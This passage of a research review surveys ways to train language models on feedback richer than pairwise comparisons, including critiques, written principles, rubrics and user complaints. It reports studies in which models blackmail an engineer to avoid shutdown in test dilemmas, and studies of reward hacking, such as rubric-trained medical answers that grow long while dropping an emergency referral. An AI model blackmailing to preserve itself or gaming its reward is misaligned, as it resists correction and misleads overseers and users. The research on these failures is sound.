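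Developers have since turned largely to reinforcement learning that checks the final answer automatically and needs no annotators. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that this works in mathematics because there are so many possible wrong answers that a model rarely reaches the right one through bad reasoning. They found very few such cases when they tested recent models on a standard set of 500 problems. Step labels had been most useful for correcting bad reasoning behind right answers, so developers had less reason to pay for them once this fault became rare.

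The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) points out that models can exploit flaws in an automatic checker, and that higher scores do not always mean better reasoning. Most requests also have no answer that a program can check.

### Written criticism

Written comments can describe any fault, but developers need a way to train on them. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, developed a method called imitation learning from language feedback, which has three steps:

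1. A model writes an answer, a person comments on its most important shortcoming, and the model writes several revisions that try to follow the comment.
2. A language model picks the revision that best incorporates the comment.
3. Developers fine-tune the original model to produce the chosen revision directly, without seeing the first draft or the comment.

The experiment used summaries of Reddit posts. For each of 5,000 posts, an annotator compared two summaries, commented on a third and wrote an ideal summary. The first three summaries came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions. Judges then compared the summaries from each trained model with the human-written ones.

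| Method | Preferred over the human summary |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, no further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the first drafts | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the revisions | 31.3% |
| The same, choosing the best of 64 summaries with a comparison-trained reward model | 50.8% |

In the last row, the main result, language feedback and comparisons together matched human quality and beat either alone. The 50.8% comes from a separate round of judging, though, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other rows. Comparisons alone did better than language feedback alone. Using the comparison-trained reward model to choose among 64 summaries from the instruction-tuned GPT-3 beat every fine-tuning method, but it required generating 64 summaries for each post.

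The comments themselves helped modestly. Scheurer and colleagues got more than half of the improvement from 22.5% to 31.3% by fine-tuning GPT-3 on the uncorrected drafts, without any human feedback. In another test, judges preferred the revision over the first draft 59.4% of the time when the model revised without the comment, and 63.9% when it was given the comment. Picking the best of five revisions raised this to 69.1%.

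Comments were also slow to write. A comparison took 62 seconds on average, a comment 183 and a full summary 196. The 5,000 comments therefore took about as long as 15,000 comparisons would have, and the experiment did not test what effect those extra comparisons would have had.

Language models, especially small ones, used to struggle to follow written feedback, but this obstacle has largely disappeared. In a simple test of following written corrections, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter version 8.2%. By 2026, researchers were training 4-billion-parameter models to write detailed criticism themselves.

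### Teaching reward models to criticize

Comments can also improve the reward model, though early results were discouraging. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues asked annotators to explain their choices, then trained a model to write such an explanation before picking the better answer. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while the same kind of model trained only to pick the better answer scored 90.0. They caution that the dataset was small and the explanations had no fixed structure.

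Work in 2026 uses human criticism to check the model's reasoning instead of training the model to copy the criticism. A generative reward model writes a critique of two answers and then picks one. Developers usually reward it for picking the same answer as the annotator. Unlike a mathematics problem, this task has only two possible results, so bad reasoning often leads to the right one. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with a flawed critique, as did 44% of those from one 7-billion-parameter model.

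Their method, RM-NLHF, gives no reward for a wrong choice, 1 for a correct one, and a bonus if the critique also makes the same main points as a human critique. Few datasets contain human critiques, so a second model learns to predict the bonus where they are missing. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 63.4% across seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% without the bonus. (The paper gives an average of 64.8%, which does not match its seven scores.) The team then trained a language model with each reward model. On a newer version of Arena Hard, AI judges preferred the one trained with RM-NLHF 52% of the time and the other 39%.

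Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, obtained larger gains by keeping more of the detail in the human critiques. They used 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of them with human critiques. From these critiques, a helper model learns to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. It then checks whether the reward model's critique covers each point correctly, misses it or gets it wrong. With m points correct, u missing and e wrong, the critique scores

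2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Three correct points, one missing and one wrong give a score of 6/9, or about 0.67. This score is added to the reward only if the model also picks the better answer. If every attempt at a pair fails, the model is given the points it missed, but not which answer was better, and tries again.

The table shows results for reward models built on Gemma3-12B and for language models trained with them. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

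| Reward model | Average on seven reward benchmarks | Trained model on IFEval | Trained model on Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison labels only | 67.4 | 83.7 | 19.2 |
| RM-NLHF, rerun by Li and colleagues | 67.2 | 84.1 | 19.7 |
| EnGRICH | 70.3 | 87.1 | 21.4 |

Before this training, the language model scored 84.8 on IFEval and 15.2 on Arena Hard. Comparison labels alone made it slightly worse at following checkable instructions, while EnGRICH made it better. This is some of the best evidence that human criticism can improve the final model, because IFEval scores don't depend on anyone's preferences.

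The rerun of RM-NLHF, however, gained almost nothing over comparison labels. In EnGRICH, the critiques improved the reward model only after the helper had learned, partly from ordinary comparison labels, to apply similar standards to the 48,000 pairs without human critiques. When Li and colleagues trained the part of the helper that lists key points on human critiques and then stopped updating it, the reward model's average fell to 66.7, below the average with comparison labels alone. It fell to 67.4 when they used the key points only on the 12,000 pairs that had human critiques.

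### What a comment adds to a choice

The strongest evidence against richer feedback comes from an analysis of HelpSteer3, a later NVIDIA dataset in which several annotators compare each pair of responses, score the strength of their preference and explain it. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* measures how well a simple statistical model can predict the majority's preference from one annotator's feedback. Most of the useful information came from the annotator's choice, and the score and comment added only a little.

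That result partly reflects what was being predicted, which was the majority's choice between two answers. The annotator's own choice is one of the votes that determine the majority. A comment saying that the third paragraph gives the wrong date could be very useful for fixing the answer and still not help predict which answer won.

The comments predicted how strongly the annotator preferred the winner. They supplied 0.89 bits of information about this strength beyond what the choice revealed, and almost none after the researchers shuffled the comments among annotators. Some of this may be repetition, since an annotator may simply write that one answer is "slightly better". A developer who wants only the strength can ask for it directly, which is much less work for annotators than writing an explanation.

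## Can richer feedback be supplied at scale?

Annotators take about three times as long to write a comment as to make a comparison, so detailed human feedback quickly becomes expensive. Developers can instead write general principles once, have models produce the detailed criticism, or collect the corrections and complaints that users already make. All three still need some information from people, but much less per answer.

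### Written principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human judgments about harm with a short list of principles. They started at Anthropic with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and trained a new one in two stages:

1. The helpful model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. It criticizes its answer in light of a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it, and it repeats this several times. Developers then fine-tune a pre-trained model on the rewritten answers.
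2. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model reads both, along with a principle, and picks the less harmful one. These choices help train a reward model, and the rest works as in RLHF.

In the second stage, a model applies the principles by comparing pairs of answers, so the feedback is again pairwise. The labels contain slightly more information than a choice alone, because they record the model's probability for each answer. Bai and colleagues found that these probabilities worked much better than recording only the winner.

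People supplied 16 principles for each stage, a few worked examples, many of the prompts, and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons. Models generated all 182,831 harmlessness comparisons.

Crowdworkers judged the final model less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels, at a given level of helpfulness. But the test favored the new model, because these crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained their objections, while the older labels had often rewarded evasive refusals. This change in instructions also supports using written principles, since developers who change their minds about evasiveness can rewrite a sentence instead of collecting tens of thousands of new labels.

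The written criticism in the first stage was often inaccurate or overstated, and large models produced almost equally harmless revisions without it. Too much training in the second stage made the model harsh or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI labels more directly. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. For each task, the Google team trained one reward model on human choices and another on choices made by PaLM 2 Large, one of Google's main language models at the time. PaLM 2 Large followed written instructions to make its choices. People judged the results.

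| Test | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred over the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answers preferred over the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Answers rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons on the first two tasks, judges had no significant preference. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining the two brought no improvement over human labels alone, which suggests that the AI labels added little new information. Liu and colleagues point out that the approach depends on how well the model's choices match people's and how its biases affect training.

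Lee and colleagues also tried a version without comparisons. A small PaLM 2 model rated each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and the average rating, weighted by the probability of each number, became the reward. In 60% of cases, judges preferred the resulting summaries to those from a model trained on the same small model's comparisons. This doesn't prove that ratings are a better format, because the direct ratings applied to the answers the model was currently writing, whereas the reward model had learned from an earlier version's answers.

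### Teaching the reasons

A comparison made under a written principle still doesn't include the reasons the winning answer was better. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on the reasons directly. They wanted to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved across three such tests. A token is a word or part of a word.

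| Additional training | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 3% |
| More of this data, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice data contained only conversations in which a user had to make the decision, yet it worked as well as 28 times as much data about dilemmas like those in the test. It also improved results on a separate automated audit. Training on cases like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate audits, so it could hide a problem without fixing it.

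Kutasov and colleagues also used the reward model from their RLHF training to select examples of good behavior. This worked even less well than having a language model filter out bad examples, because the reward model's scores were a poor measure of behavior in these situations.

Models wrote nearly all the training text. Claude drafted the dilemmas and answers, then rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. Without this final step, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

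In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

This is good evidence that reasons can carry over to new situations better than examples of good behavior alone. It is not a direct test against pairwise comparisons, and the audits cover only some of the ways a model could misbehave. The researchers recommend using reasons and examples together.

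### Criticism written by models

Models can also criticize individual answers, which may help annotators notice more errors. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to point out flaws in summaries, and people who read these critiques found more flaws. OpenAI's CriticGPT applied the idea to code in 2024. It caught more bugs than paid reviewers but also reported some that did not exist. Reviewers working with CriticGPT still made the final judgment, and they reported fewer of these false bugs than it did alone.

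Removing the person is riskier. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer. A model that makes an error because it lacks a fact will not find that fact by criticizing its own answer. Search results and error messages can supply the missing fact, although the model may still misunderstand what went wrong.

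Even a good critique improves only one answer unless the model learns from it. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the model attempt a problem, read a critique and revise its answer. They then train it to make the revised answer more probable given the original prompt alone, so it learns to answer that way without the critique.

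The adjustment depends on how much better the revision is than the average first attempt. If a quarter of first attempts are correct, a correct revision gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and an incorrect one gets −0.25. Scheurer and colleagues' earlier method also trained on revisions, but only imitated the best ones and did not learn from failures. Song and colleagues also tested a second method, which trains the model to predict the critique.

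| Task | Numerical reward only | Learning from revisions | Learning to predict critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Creative writing (LitBench, out of 10) | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains were large on puzzles but small in mathematics. They shrank when the researchers replaced the critiques with a statement of whether the answer was correct, so the content of the critiques mattered. Simply letting the model revise during ordinary reinforcement learning did little to improve its first attempts on most tasks.

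These critiques came from a 235-billion-parameter model rather than from people, and the model being trained had 8 billion parameters. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect knowledge transferred from the larger model.

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) improved an 8-billion-parameter model without using a larger one. The model wrote a program, received feedback such as an error message, and used it to recalculate the probability of each token in its attempt. Training then moved the original probabilities toward the recalculated ones. The model scored 48.8% on competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2% for a strong method that used only numerical rewards.

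### Turning a rubric into a reward

Developers increasingly use rubrics for tasks without an automatic check. A judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion in the rubric, and the reward is usually the combined weight of the criteria met divided by the combined weight of all the criteria.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, generate rubrics from prompts alone, without human preference labels. An answer gets full, half or no credit on each criterion. The reward is a weighted average of this rubric score, an overall rating and, where possible, automated checks of requirements such as word limits. Training on this reward raised four models' average scores on five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points. These gains are relative to the starting models, so they don't show that rubrics work better than human comparisons.

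*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead creates a new rubric for each pair of answers. A judge model identifies the important differences between the answers, uses a general guide to choose weighted criteria, and scores each criterion from −2 to 2. The weighted average of these scores is the overall preference. For example, weights of 5, 3 and 2 with scores of 1, −1 and 2 give (5 − 3 + 4)/10, or 0.6 in favor of the first answer.

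The system averaged 89.4 on four reward-model benchmarks, compared with 84.3 for the best open reward model of the usual single-score kind. The judge had 235 billion parameters and the reward model 8 billion, but size does not explain the whole advantage. When both approaches used the same 8-billion-parameter base model, the rubric system still led 82.6 to 77.6.

Comparisons remained important. When the large judge used rubrics to score answers separately instead of in pairs, its average score fell to 86.1. Experts wrote the first version of the guide, and an automated search then kept the edits that best matched human labels on about 2,000 pairs. This raised the score on one benchmark from 85.4 to 90.7, with far fewer preference pairs than the 26 million used to train the 8-billion-parameter reward model.

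Jia and colleagues also trained language models with each reward. The rubric system raised the average on five benchmarks from 68.4 to 71.3, but most of the gain came from a single benchmark.

A rubric can work well for judging existing answers and still be a poor target for training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with the usual weighted sum. The paper measured how well the model's answers covered detailed criteria like those used in training, and measured their appropriateness with separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer stated an emergency referral clearly.

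| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with disqualifying faults | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When told "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the weighted sum wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The reward had encouraged this behavior. When the researchers edited sample answers before training, merely naming a relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

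Grouping the criteria reduces this incentive. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, one for an emergency referral and four for minor tips. An answer with every tip but no referral scores 80% under a weighted sum. If the referral and two of the tips form a group that earns credit only when all three are present, the same answer scores 40%.

Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without changing any wording, while making answers 42% shorter barely helped. Even the best version remained far below the starting model. A language model, not doctors, scored both measures. But in two other tests, judge models that saw the answers without any rubric also favored the starting model, by 66% and 94%.

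The problem does not affect every subject. In writing, the weighted-sum reward improved appropriateness by 16 points. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) had found a similar conflict between rubric scores and overall judgments, and attributed it to rubrics that omitted important faults. Models can easily write long lists of criteria, but someone still has to decide which faults no number of minor strengths can offset.

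### Edits and complaints from users

Users often correct a model's drafts for their own purposes, so developers can get corrections without paying for them. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents PRELUDE, a framework in which a user edits a writing assistant's draft and a language model infers a written description of what the user wanted. If someone keeps turning paragraphs into lists, the description might be "short bullet points". To reduce how much the user has to edit, the assistant retrieves these descriptions when it works on similar documents and adds them to its prompt. The experiments used simulated users, so they did not test how consistently real people edit.

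Users also complain in conversation, and a complaint can identify a specific fault, unlike the thumbs-up clicks that contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether this information helps a model revise its answers in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They collected complaints from real conversations and kept about half of them, those that would apply to anyone asking the same question. This excluded personal preferences, such as when a user asks for a recipe and then wants it to be vegan.

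They also planted errors in good answers and generated matching complaints. Two models then revised the answers with and without the complaints, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether each revision fixed the error. In a separate test, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the better of the two revisions.

| Revising model and data | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Revision the judge preferred more often |
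|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | Without feedback |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 49.2% | 80.8% | With feedback |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% | Without feedback |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% | Without feedback |

The judge's preference would be reasonable if both revisions fixed the fault and the one made without feedback was better in other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the fault and the other did not. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, the judge picked the one that fixed the fault in 54.6% of cases with planted errors and 34% of cases with real complaints.

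The judge could recognize the planted errors in an easier test, choosing the original answer at least 96.6% of the time over a copy that differed only in the error. Revisions also differ in tone, length and layout, and those made without feedback contained more purely stylistic changes. The judge seems to have given these changes too much weight. It also did worse on faults that a similar model could not fix without help, which would be expected if the two models tended to miss the same errors.

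The results for planted errors are more reliable than those for real complaints. Human checks agreed closely with the automatic verdicts on whether a planted error was fixed (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but only weakly for real complaints (0.24). The experiment tested only revisions and did not train a model on the feedback.

Still, it shows why pairwise win rates can be a poor way to evaluate richer feedback. If a user reports a wrong date, the evaluation should first check whether the revision corrects it without introducing new errors. A pairwise comparison can then measure overall quality. Replacing the model judge with a person may not be enough, because the annotators in this study found the long, specialized answers very difficult to compare. A developer who used such a model judge to label training pairs for RLAIF could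 also reward the revision that left the user's complaint unresolved.
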